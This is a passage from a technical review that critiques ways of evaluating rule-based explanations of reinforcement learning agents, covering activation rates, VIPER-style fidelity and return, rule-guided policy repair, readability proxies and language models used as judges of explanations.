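This comparison is where it matters most that the distance between two rule sets learned from the same defender is missing. If that distance were only 0.1, the explanation would be much more convincing, because the rules of different defenders would differ much more than two sets of rules for the same defender. If it were 0.7, the comparison between defenders would contain almost no information about teamwork. Veronese and colleagues could also compare the same defender across the five seeds to show how much its rules depend on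 the training run.

The comparison between defenders and the adversary has a further problem, because the same features mean different things in their rules. In a defender's rules, `agent_0` is the adversary and `landmark_0` is the goal. In the adversary's rules, `agent_0` is one of the defenders and `landmark_0` is one of the two landmarks. Giving both rule sets the context `agent_0(south, 5)` therefore compares how a defender responds to a nearby adversary with how the adversary responds to a nearby defender. These are different situations, so a large difference is unsurprising. A fairer test would describe one moment of a game from each player's point of view and compare the actions the rules derive.

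### Shuffling the constants

Feature coverage, averaged over both warehouse robots, stayed high throughout training for `ego`, which records what the robot is carrying. Coverage rose for `good_shelf`, fell from 25% to 20% for `goal`, and stayed low for `agent`, the position of the other robot. `good_shelf` was much more prominent in the rules for `load` alone than in the full set of rules. In Simple Adversary, `agent_0`, the opponent, had the most coverage, and the other three features had similar coverage to one another.

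Veronese and colleagues checked these results with a constant-permutation test. They randomly changed the constants in one feature, for example from `ego(g)` (carrying a good shelf) to `ego(b)` (carrying a bad one), and recalculated the activation rate. A large drop means the rules depend on that feature.

The printed rule for loading a good shelf requires `ego(n)`, which means that the robot carries nothing. If the test changes this fact to `ego(g)` in a recorded step where an empty-handed robot loads a good shelf, the rule no longer fires, and the step stops counting towards the rate for `load`. Changing the other robot's position has no effect, because the rule doesn't include that position.

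In the warehouse, shuffling `ego` or `good_shelf` reduced the activation rate much more than shuffling `goal` or `agent`. Veronese and colleagues suggest that a designer who wants fewer features could most likely remove `agent`.

The test is less independent of feature coverage than it looks. All ten printed warehouse rules include `ego`, so changing its value can stop any of them from firing. Only three include `agent`, and two of those hold at any distance, so only a change of direction can affect them. The text of the rules therefore largely determines the order of the drops, and feature coverage is computed from the same text. Random changes also break conditions on some features more often than on others. Any change to `ego`, which has three possible values, breaks the condition, whereas a changed distance often still satisfies an inequality.

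Before removing `agent`, a designer could learn new rules without it and see whether the activation rate falls. A better test of how much `agent` matters to the robot would be to change the other robot's position in the network's input and count how often the robot chooses a different action. The other robot may matter in only a few steps, when the two are about to block each other, and an average over all steps would hide this.

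In Simple Adversary, shuffling any feature had only a small effect. Veronese and colleagues conclude that all the features are equally important. But the effect would also be small if the rules barely depended on any of them. The rules for moving right fire in most positions, so they would often keep firing when a distance changes. The result also fits poorly with feature coverage, which identified `agent_0` as the most relevant.

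The paper presents feature coverage as more detailed than standard feature-importance methods, which treat the policy as a whole. Veronese and colleagues report no results from such a method on the same agents, so their experiments don't show whether it would agree with feature coverage on which features matter.

### Rules in larger and harder versions

To test whether rules transfer, Veronese and colleagues took the final rules from the original warehouse and calculated their activation rates on recordings from three other versions. "Hard" versions have only one good shelf at a time, and "Large" versions have a bigger grid with 80 shelves. The rates generally fell, especially on the larger grid, but the rate for `load` stayed high in every version. They therefore suggest that the `load` rules might help agents learn in more difficult warehouses.

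These warehouses are still small. According to PyPI, the paper's "Small" and "Large" warehouses match the dimensions of the simulator's "tiny" and "small" presets. The two bigger presets, with 320 and 464 cells, remain untested.

Some of the decline may come from what a robot can see, because no rule for an empty-handed robot applies without a good shelf within its three-cell range. With the robots and the good shelves at random positions, the chances are:

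| Version | Grid | Good shelves | At least one good shelf in view | Other robot in view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 11 × 10 | 2 | 52% | 31% |
| Small/Hard | 11 × 10 | 1 | 31% | 31% |
| Large | 20 × 10 | 2 | 33% | 19% |
| Large/Hard | 20 × 10 | 1 | 19% | 19% |

Trained robots don't move at random, so these figures are only a rough guide. The figures are consistent with the larger drop on the bigger grid, where a robot sees both the good shelves and its partner less often. The robots may therefore follow the same strategy in every version while the rules apply to fewer of their steps.

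The result for `load` is also unsurprising. In every version of the warehouse, a robot that delivers good shelves has to load them from underneath, so a rule describing this condition will have a high activation rate for any competent robot, even if its strategy differs from that of the robots the rule came from. Because activation rate ignores false derivations, the experiment doesn't establish how often the rule would derive `load` at the wrong moment.

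In Simple Adversary, the other versions placed the landmarks closer together or further apart. The activation rates changed less than in the warehouse, and Veronese and colleagues conclude that these rules generalise well. In the easier version, however, some conditions become trivial. For example, one of the defenders' rules is to move left if the goal is to the west and at most 1.5 units away. The landmarks in this version lie within 0.5 units of the centre, so the goal is never more than 1.5 units to the west of a defender inside the original square, and the rule reduces to moving left whenever the goal is to the west.

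In the harder version, a landmark can be three units away from a player inside the original square. Scaling turns this distance into 30, but the stated distances stop at 20. The results for this version depend on how the feature map handles larger values, which the paper doesn't explain.

It is also unclear which agents produced the new recordings. If they come from agents trained in each version, the test measures how well the old rules describe different policies. If they come from the original agents in new surroundings, it measures whether the rules still describe the same policies.

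### Whether borrowed rules help an agent learn

A high activation rate in a new environment means the rules match what an agent there already does. To find out whether the rules help an agent learn, researchers have to train one agent with them and one without. The same group did this in two other studies, but did not use activation rates to select the rules.

In *Sample-Efficient Neurosymbolic Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Veronese, Farinelli and Meli (2026) gave rules for DoorKey to a deep Q-network. In this grid game, an agent fetches a key, opens the door of the same colour and walks to a goal. The rules came from another team's work on a 5 by 5 grid. On an 8 by 8 grid with two or four keys, agents with the rules had more than twice the average return of a standard deep Q-network over five seeds. The researchers left out the 16 by 16 grid with four keys because every method did poorly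 there.

Their method needs a number $\rho$ for how far to trust the rules. When the agent explores, actions that the rules suggest get the weight $\rho$ and all others get $1 - \rho$, and the weights are then scaled to add up to 1. DoorKey has five actions. If the rules suggest one of them and $\rho = 0.8$, its probability is

$$\frac{0.8}{0.8 + 4 \times 0.2} = 0.5$$

compared with 0.2 without the rules. At $\rho = 0.99$ it rises to 0.96, so the agent hardly tries anything else. Performance suffered when $\rho$ was 0.5 or lower and also when it was close to 1.

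The researchers chose 0.8 by experiment because they had no information about how reliable the rules were. A computed metric could help. The right value of $\rho$ depends on how often a suggested action is good, and precision comes closer to measuring this than activation rate does, at least if the recorded agent plays well.

*Sample-efficient Neuro-symbolic Proximal Policy Optimization* (Murari, Veronese and Meli, 2026) compares two ways of giving rules to a PPO agent. The first raises the probability of the actions the rules suggest at the point where the agent selects an action. The second adds a term to the training objective that draws the network towards the rules. Both fade out during training.

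The better method depended on the task:

| Task | Rules applied when choosing actions | Rules added to the training objective |
|---|---|---|
| DoorKey, 16 × 16 grid, four keys | Near-optimal, the only method to achieve this | Did not reach this level |
| Fetching coffee and mail in an office | Fastest start, but levelled off lower | Slower start, highest final return |
| Touching coloured balls in two required orders | Highest return, close to 0.6 | Worse than PPO without rules |

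Within each task, both methods used the same rules. In the task with coloured balls, these rules helped learning with one method and harmed it with the other. No score calculated from the rules and recordings alone could have predicted both results. Whether rules are worth transferring therefore also depends on how the new agent uses them.

The proposal about `load` could be tested directly by training four groups of new robots in the large warehouse: one with only the `load` rules, one with only the movement rules, one with all the rules, and one with none. If activation rate is a good guide to useful knowledge, the first group should learn faster than the second. But the movement rules might be more valuable, since a robot has to find a shelf before it can load one.

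### The researchers' plans and the paper's status

In their conclusion, Veronese and colleagues define confidence as how reliably the rules match the agent's decisions and reflect stable patterns in its behaviour. Under this definition, activation rate does not measure how certain the network is, and confidence in the warehouse rules is low, except for `load`.

They also write that activation rates estimate how trustworthy the rules for each action are. They ran no study with people, so they don't know whether readers would use the rates this way. A study could test this by showing one group of participants the warehouse rules alone and another group the rules with their activation rates, then asking both groups to predict the robots' actions. If the rates help, people who see them should rely on the `load` rules and be more sceptical of the rest.

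Veronese and colleagues plan to combine their metrics with evaluations by users, including experts. They also want to learn rules about sequences of events, which could help with the warehouse, where a turn often makes sense only as preparation for the next step. In addition, they want to use the learned rules to improve training and transfer, and to apply the metrics to more complex systems, such as robots that work with people. Their experiment code is published, so others should be able to run the missing control fairly easily.

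The preprint uses the layout of the Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research (JAIR) and names the journal's special track on logical constraints in deep learning. Submissions to the track closed on 30 September 2025, after an extension announced in Logic List's *JAIR Special Track on Integration of Logical Constraints in Deep Learning*. The preprint's header gives a publication date of July 2026 but no article number. JAIR adds accepted papers to the track's page when it publishes them, and this paper was not among the four listed there on 28 July 2026.

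## Computational experiments: other measures of rule-based policies

Veronese and colleagues score rules by comparing them with recordings and with other rules. Other researchers let the rules control the agent and measure the return, use rules to look for faults in a policy, or estimate how hard a policy is to follow without running a user study. Letting the rules control the agent can reveal problems that the activation rate doesn't show, because rules that match almost every recorded step may still crash the car.

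### Fidelity and return

Much of this work builds on VIPER, which Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) introduced in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*. VIPER turns a trained network into a decision tree in which each path from the root to a leaf is a rule.

VIPER extends an older method called DAgger, which fits a model to the network's actions and then lets the model act. For every state the model reaches, DAgger records the action the network would have taken, adds it to the training data and fits the next model. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) points out that DAgger uses only the network's chosen action and ignores its estimates of return. VIPER uses those estimates to concentrate on states where a mistake could be expensive. According to *MAVIPER* (2022), which extends the method to several agents, the weight of a state $s$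 is

$$V^*(s) - \min_a Q^*(s,a)$$

where $Q^*(s,a)$ is the expected return after action $a$ and $V^*(s)$ is the expected return if the network chooses. Suppose a car is crossing ahead, and the estimates for braking, holding speed and accelerating are 0.9, 0.8 and −4. The weight is 4.9. On an empty road with estimates of 0.85, 0.88 and 0.9, it is 0.05. VIPER therefore samples the first state 98 times as often. It fits a series of trees in this way and keeps the best one.

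When a network outputs only action probabilities, Bastani and colleagues use the logarithm of each probability as the estimate, so the method would also work for the warehouse robots.

They also give a formula for the return that a substitute policy $\pi$ loses compared with the network's policy $\pi^*$. For an episode of $T$ steps without discounting, and in slightly simplified notation, it is

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi) = T \cdot \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \pi}\big[V^*(s) - Q^*(s, \pi(s))\big]$$

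where $J$ is the expected return and the average runs over the states that the substitute itself reaches. Fidelity on the agent's recordings differs from this in two ways. It counts every mistake equally, and it covers the states the agent reached.

Either difference can hide the fact that a rule set is a bad substitute for the agent. Suppose a rule set matches the agent on 19 of the 20 steps in every drive, but accelerates on the one step where the agent brakes for a crossing car. Its fidelity is 95%, but every drive ends in a collision. If the mistakes instead occur at random on 5% of steps, the rules complete 20 steps without a mistake only 36% of the time, and after the first mistake the car may be in a state that no recording contains.

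*Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2025) compared DAgger with plain copying of the network's recorded actions. Policies from DAgger earned higher rewards on both simple control tasks and simulated robots, which supports the view that the states the substitute itself reaches are important.

*Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) warns that trees from VIPER perform poorly when a tree can't approximate the network well. But low fidelity doesn't always mean low return. In a maze with two equally short routes, a tree could take one route while the network takes the other, disagreeing with it at most steps but earning the same return.

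### Ten rules for playing Mario

*Synthesising Reinforcement Learning Policies through Set-Valued Inductive Rule Learning* (Coppens, Steckelmacher and colleagues, 2021) presents a rule learner designed for states where several actions are equally good. The first example is a 20 by 20 grid in which an agent walks to the top right corner. The agent loses 1 point per step and 10 for entering a muddy cell. In most cells, going up and going right are equally good.

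If the grid has no mud, and the agent always goes up first while the rules always go right first, the two agree in only 38 of the 399 cells outside the goal, a fidelity of about 10%. Their returns are still identical from every starting cell.

Coppens and colleagues avoid penalising the rules for this by giving each state a set of acceptable actions. An action is acceptable if the network gives it at least 90% of the probability of its favourite action. With probabilities of 0.45, 0.42 and 0.13, the threshold is 0.405, so the first two actions are acceptable. The learner then scores each candidate rule with

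$$\frac{\hat{E}}{E} \times \left(\frac{\hat{P}}{\hat{E}} - \frac{P}{E}\right)$$

where $E$ is the number of recorded steps, $P$ is the number on which the rule's action is acceptable, and $\hat{E}$ and $\hat{P}$ are the same counts for the steps on which the rule fires. If jumping is acceptable on 60 of 100 steps, and a rule for jumping fires on 50 steps and is right on 40 of them, its score is 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.6) = 0.1. A rule that always jumps scores 1 × (0.6 − 0.6) = 0, whereas its activation rate would be perfect.

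On the grid, the learner produced two rules: go right until the right-hand edge, then go up. They summarise the policy well but lead the agent through the mud. A second phase added the exceptions around the mud and restored the best possible return, but the list grew to seven rules.

The main test was a level of a Mario game, in which a network receives the 10 by 10 squares around Mario as input and can press one of five buttons or none. The learner produced ten rules from 50 recorded episodes, and the rules apply in order. Seven of them, including the default for all remaining cases, make Mario jump. Jumping is most often the best action, but Mario has to move right to finish the level, and the rules earned a low return.

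The second phase collects the states in which the network and the rules disagree and refines the rule responsible. One jumping rule, for example, gained a seven-condition exception that moves Mario right. Over 50 episodes, the refined rules earned about as much as the network.

This result supports the refined rules, but a reader would probably start with the original ten. Coppens and colleagues present the two versions as a hierarchy, with the ten rules as an overview and the refinements as details. They report no fidelity for either version, so the experiment doesn't show how much fidelity and return diverged. The network also controls Mario while the second phase collects disagreements, so, unlike VIPER, the method doesn't sample states that only the rules would reach.

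Sets of acceptable actions could help with the low activation rates for movement in the warehouse. An ILASP example in which a robot turns left excludes every other action, even if the network gave turning right almost the same probability. Researchers could exclude only the clearly worse actions and count a step as explained if the rules derive any acceptable one. Veronese and colleagues attribute the low rates to interchangeable movements. If the rates stayed low under this count, that explanation would be wrong.

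### Using rules to find and repair weaknesses

In *Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement* (IJCAI 2025), Tappler, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues tested whether rules help to improve a policy. They trained deep Q-networks on six Pac-Man levels and five highway-env driving tasks, including Intersection, with five networks per task.

For each network, they learned rules from 600 episodes. Some rules describe when the agent takes an action, and others when it avoids one, such as "don't go north if there is a wall to the north". They kept a rule only if its accuracy was at least 0.9 and its coverage at least 0.01. Accuracy here means precision, and coverage is the share of all steps on which the rule fires.

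This filter would remove most of the misleading rules that activation rate allows. An unconditional rule for accelerating fails unless the car accelerates on at least 90% of steps. But the filter also removes accurate rules for rare situations, such as an emergency braking rule that applies on one step in 200 and so has a coverage of 0.005.

Next, they extended each rule to situations that should be equivalent. A rule about a wall to the north gives three more for the other directions, and a rule about one vehicle gives rules about the others. They then forced the agent to follow the extended rules for 100 or 250 episodes. If the average return rose significantly (p < 0.05), they counted this as a weakness in the policy, because the agent had learned to act well in one situation but not in equivalent ones. For example, some Pac-Man agents still walked into walls in certain directions.

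As a control, they generated random rules of similar length from the same feature values. They also combined the most useful rule sets and compared the result with a network trained for twice as long. The results for driving were as follows:

| Task | Extended rules that found a weakness | Random rules that found one | Return of the network | Return with rules | Return after double training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
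| Highway | 5% | 14% | 41.7 | 110.4 | 68.9 |
| Highway, fast version | 12% | 20% | 48.1 | 193.8 | 74.3 |
| Merge | 16% | 24% | 23.8 | 28.7 | 25.6 |
| Intersection | 12% | 0% | 11.5 | 12.7 | 11.7 |
| Roundabout | 11% | 6% | 361.0 | 777.2 | 499.0 |

In Pac-Man, 8% to 16% of the extended rule sets revealed a weakness, compared with at most 4% of the random ones, and the combined rules raised the return by 20% to 52%.

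The gains in return are strong evidence that rules can repair a policy, although the reported averages may be a little high if they include the episodes that Tappler and colleagues used to choose the rules. The detection rates are less convincing. With a threshold of 0.05, up to 5% of rule sets that make no difference would pass by chance, and the detection rate for extended rules on the highway task was also 5%. Random rules also found more weaknesses than extended rules in three of the five driving tasks.

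A rule's success in this test also doesn't show that it describes the agent. An extended rule raises the return because the agent was not already following it. Rules that improve the driving can therefore help an engineer fix the car, but predicting what the car will do requires the rules it actually follows, including the bad ones.

### Comparing a learned agent with a hand-written one

Usually nobody knows the true rules behind an agent's behaviour. *Interpreting Deep Q-Networks* (Pawlicki, Dobies and colleagues, 2024) uses a hand-written logical agent for the game Wumpus World as a partial substitute. In this game, the player explores a dark grid, picks up gold and returns to the entrance while avoiding pits and a monster. A breeze signals a pit in a neighbouring cell, and a stench signals the monster.

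They also trained three deep Q-networks: a baseline, one with rewards that encouraged exploration, and one with a memory of earlier observations. They fitted a decision tree to the recorded behaviour of each agent, including the hand-written one, and extracted the rules from the tree. Two rules match if the Jaccard index of their conditions is at least 0.6, whereas syntactic distance would require them to be identical.

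| Agent | Rules | Matches with the hand-written agent | Games won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline network | 12 | 4 | 31.5% |
| Exploring network | 12 | 5 | 38.0% |
| Network with memory | 13 | 7 | 45.2% |
| Hand-written agent | 9 | | 50.8% |

The published definition of a match compares the conditions of two rules but not their actions. For example, one rule of the hand-written agent (turn if you are at the entrance without gold and feel neither a breeze nor a wall) matches a rule of the exploring network that has three of the same four conditions but has the action "move forward". Applying the definition to the printed rules gives five matches for the baseline network and six for the exploring one. The published counts are four and five, which can be reproduced only by adding the sensible requirement that matching rules have the same action.

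In Pawlicki and colleagues' experiments, as the grid grew from 4 by 4 to 7 by 7, the network with memory went from 7 matches with the hand-written rules to 16, but its share of games won fell from 43.7% to 15.2%. These results contradict their conclusion that closer agreement with the hand-written rules goes with better play. The 16 matches on the largest grid exceed the hand-written agent's 13 rules because one rule can match several others.

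The trees are a weak basis for comparing the agents, since each predicts its agent's action only about 70% of the time. If two trees are both wrong in 30% of a shared set of states, the agents' true rate of disagreement could be up to 60 percentage points higher or lower than the rate between their rules. The hand-written agent stores which cells are safe, but its tree receives only the current observations. The extraction also produced nine rules for this agent in one comparison on the 4 by 4 grid and seven in another, although its program stayed the same. Some of the differences between agents may therefore come from the extraction.

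### Estimating reading effort without readers

Kohler and colleagues propose two measures of how hard a policy is to follow. The time a computer takes to choose one action is a proxy for the work a person would do to find that action by hand. The size of the program in bytes is a proxy for the work of reading the whole policy. The two can differ a lot, since a tree with a thousand leaves is long to read, but finding one action in it may take only ten comparisons.

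The two measures are not meaningful if one policy runs as optimised matrix code and another as a chain of conditions. Every policy is therefore rewritten as a plain Python program without loops or matrix operations, a process called unfolding. For example, a linear policy for a small driving task becomes three formulas and a few comparisons that pick the highest result.

The experiments used about 40,000 policies extracted from existing networks: linear formulas, decision trees, oblique trees (whose conditions combine several inputs) and small neural networks. Before unfolding, policies of the same type had almost the same scores even when their sizes were very different, which conflicts with earlier evidence that people find larger models of one type harder to interpret. After unfolding, the scores varied with size.

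Trees did better than neural networks on computing time, which agrees with earlier user studies in which people found trees easier to understand than equations. On program size, however, neural networks could do better than trees with a similar number of parameters. Kohler and colleagues defend the program-size result with Lipton's argument that a compact network may be easier to grasp as a whole than a very deep tree.

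This makes the validation rather weak. Whichever type had scored better, they could have cited either the user studies or Lipton's argument to support the result. They also recruited no participants, so nobody knows whether a policy with a good score helps people predict an agent better. In the experiment with alien diets, new concepts slowed readers far more than extra lines did, and neither computing time nor bytes would reproduce that difference.

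For the driving rules, a score based on unfolding would still be better than a literal count, because an unfolded braking rule would contain separate checks for each vehicle. The score would therefore reflect the work of applying the rule in traffic.

The extracted policies also show that more readable policies don't always have lower returns. A small neural network gave the best combination of readability and return in a simulated moon landing, and a tree did in the game Pong. None of the extracted policies solved Seaquest, an Atari game whose state consists of 180 numbers.

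### Completeness, overlap and stability

Other measures, developed for classification rules, also apply to agents. Vilone and Longo (2021) and Margot and Luta (2021) propose ways to score rule sets in supervised learning. The properties usually measured are completeness (how many cases the rules cover), overlap (how many cases several rules cover at once), stability and size.

The three-rule driving example from the analysis of activation rate shows how the first two measures work. At least one rule fires on nine of the ten steps, so completeness is 0.9. More than one rule fires on steps 2, 3 and 7, so overlap is 0.3. For a policy, it is also useful to count the steps where rules derive conflicting actions. This happens only on step 7, where the rules derive both `faster` and `slower`, so the rate of conflict is 0.1. When rules conflict, a reader cannot predict what the car will do, whereas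 overlap between rules for the same action is only redundant.

Stability is how similar the rules stay when they are learned from slightly different recordings. The baseline suggested earlier would measure this by comparing rules learned from two halves of one agent's recordings.

LEAF, the framework for judging explanations of single predictions, includes a measure called prescriptivity, which concerns whether a person could use the explanation to change the model's decision.

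Prescriptivity suggests a good test for rules. Take a recorded state in which the car brakes because a crossing vehicle is 19 units away. The rule implies that the car would no longer brake for that reason if the vehicle were 21 units away. Researchers could move the vehicle in the simulator and check whether the network's action changes. If the network was responding to the vehicle's speed instead, the car would keep braking, and the rule would fail the test even though it matched every recording. Activation rate and fidelity can't detect this error because they are computed without changing the state.

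### Distances between neural policies

Semantic distance compares agents through their rules, so errors by the rule learner affect the result. Bettini and colleagues (2023) calculate behavioural distances between several agents directly from their neural policies.

A simple version for the warehouse robots would be to give both networks the same input and take half the sum of the absolute differences between their action probabilities. If one robot has probabilities of 0.51 for turning left and 0.49 for turning right, and the other has 0.49 and 0.51, the distance is 0.02. Comparing only their most likely actions would count this as complete disagreement. Averaging this distance over many states would test whether the robots became more alike during training.

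A direct distance between two networks works only if both accept the same input. This is a reasonable assumption for two warehouse robots, but in Simple Adversary the inputs differ because only the defenders' input identifies the goal landmark.

### Language models as judges

Some researchers use a language model in place of human readers. *Evaluating the effectiveness of LLMs for explainable deep reinforcement learning* (Belouadah, Ruiz-Rodríguez and colleagues, 2025) tested how well this works for written explanations of single actions. Language models wrote the explanations for agents that balanced a pole on a cart and landed a simulated spacecraft.

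Human experts gave each explanation 0, 1 or 2 points for soundness (whether it is correct about the task) and for fidelity. Fidelity has yet another meaning here, namely that the explanation mentions the inputs that a separate attribution method identified as most important. Three language models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1, then scored the same explanations by majority vote.

On 198 explanations of the landing task, the judges gave the experts' exact score 76.3% of the time for soundness and 72.2% for fidelity. That sounds good, but most explanations deserved full marks. A judge that always gave 2 points would have been right 74.7% and 70.7% of the time. Weighted kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and is 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.63 and 0.61. (The abstract gives 0.77, perhaps for a larger set that includes deliberately flawed explanations.)

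The judges were worst at intermediate cases, correctly identifying only 1 of the 12 explanations that experts had given one point for soundness and 3 of the 20 for fidelity. They also gave full marks to more than 18% of the unsound explanations. When the researchers enlarged the set by adding errors to correct explanations, the judges caught 80% of the unsound explanations in it.

Belouadah and colleagues traced the mistakes to several biases:

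- The judges rewarded fluent text with some correct points, even when other important points were vague or missing.
- They took wording too literally. One treated "assists rightward movement" as a contradiction of "increases rightward movement".
- A judge misread wording less often when a model from the same company had written the explanation.

The voting rule adds to the generosity. If the three judges give 0, 1 and 2 points, the explanation receives 2.

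The judges did better at ranking the models that wrote the explanations, with rank correlations of 0.82 for soundness and 0.77 for fidelity. The judges are therefore more useful for comparing methods than for approving a particular explanation. Newer models may make fewer mistakes as judges, but researchers would have to check them against experts again.

The greatest danger in using a language model to judge logical rules is that it may approve them because they sound plausible. It has learned that cars should brake for crossing traffic, so it may approve a braking rule whether or not the agent follows it. It might also accept the sensible verbal explanation of the warehouse robot's loading rule even though the printed conditions differ from that explanation. Researchers could test for this by giving the judge rules with deliberate errors that still sound reasonable.

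### What each measure is for

| Measure | Question | How a poor explanation can score well |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | How often do the rules choose the agent's action? | Common, easy steps outweigh rare, dangerous ones |
| Return | How well do the rules perform the task? | Competent rules can earn as much as the agent while acting differently |
| Accuracy and coverage | How often is a rule right when it fires, and how often does it fire? | An unconditional rule passes if one action is common enough |
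| Weaknesses found | Does forcing the agent to follow the rules raise its return? | Among many rule sets, some pass by luck, and helpful rules need not describe the agent |
| Matches between rules | How many rules of two agents have similar conditions? | Splitting one rule into several similar ones creates extra matches |
| Computing time | How much work does it take to find one action? | A huge tree can be fast to use and impossible to read in full |
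| Program size | How much text is there to read? | Short, meaningless names save bytes |
| Completeness | In how many states do the rules derive an action? | A default rule covers every state |
| Stability | Does the learner return similar rules from similar recordings? | A learner that always returns `slower` is perfectly stable |
| Prescriptivity | Does changing a condition change the agent's action as the rules predict? | Researchers can test only changes that the rules handle well |
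| Distance between networks | How differently do two agents act in the same states? | The choice of states can make any two agents look alike or different |
| Language model as judge | Does the explanation seem correct to the model? | Fluent text with a few correct points gets full marks |
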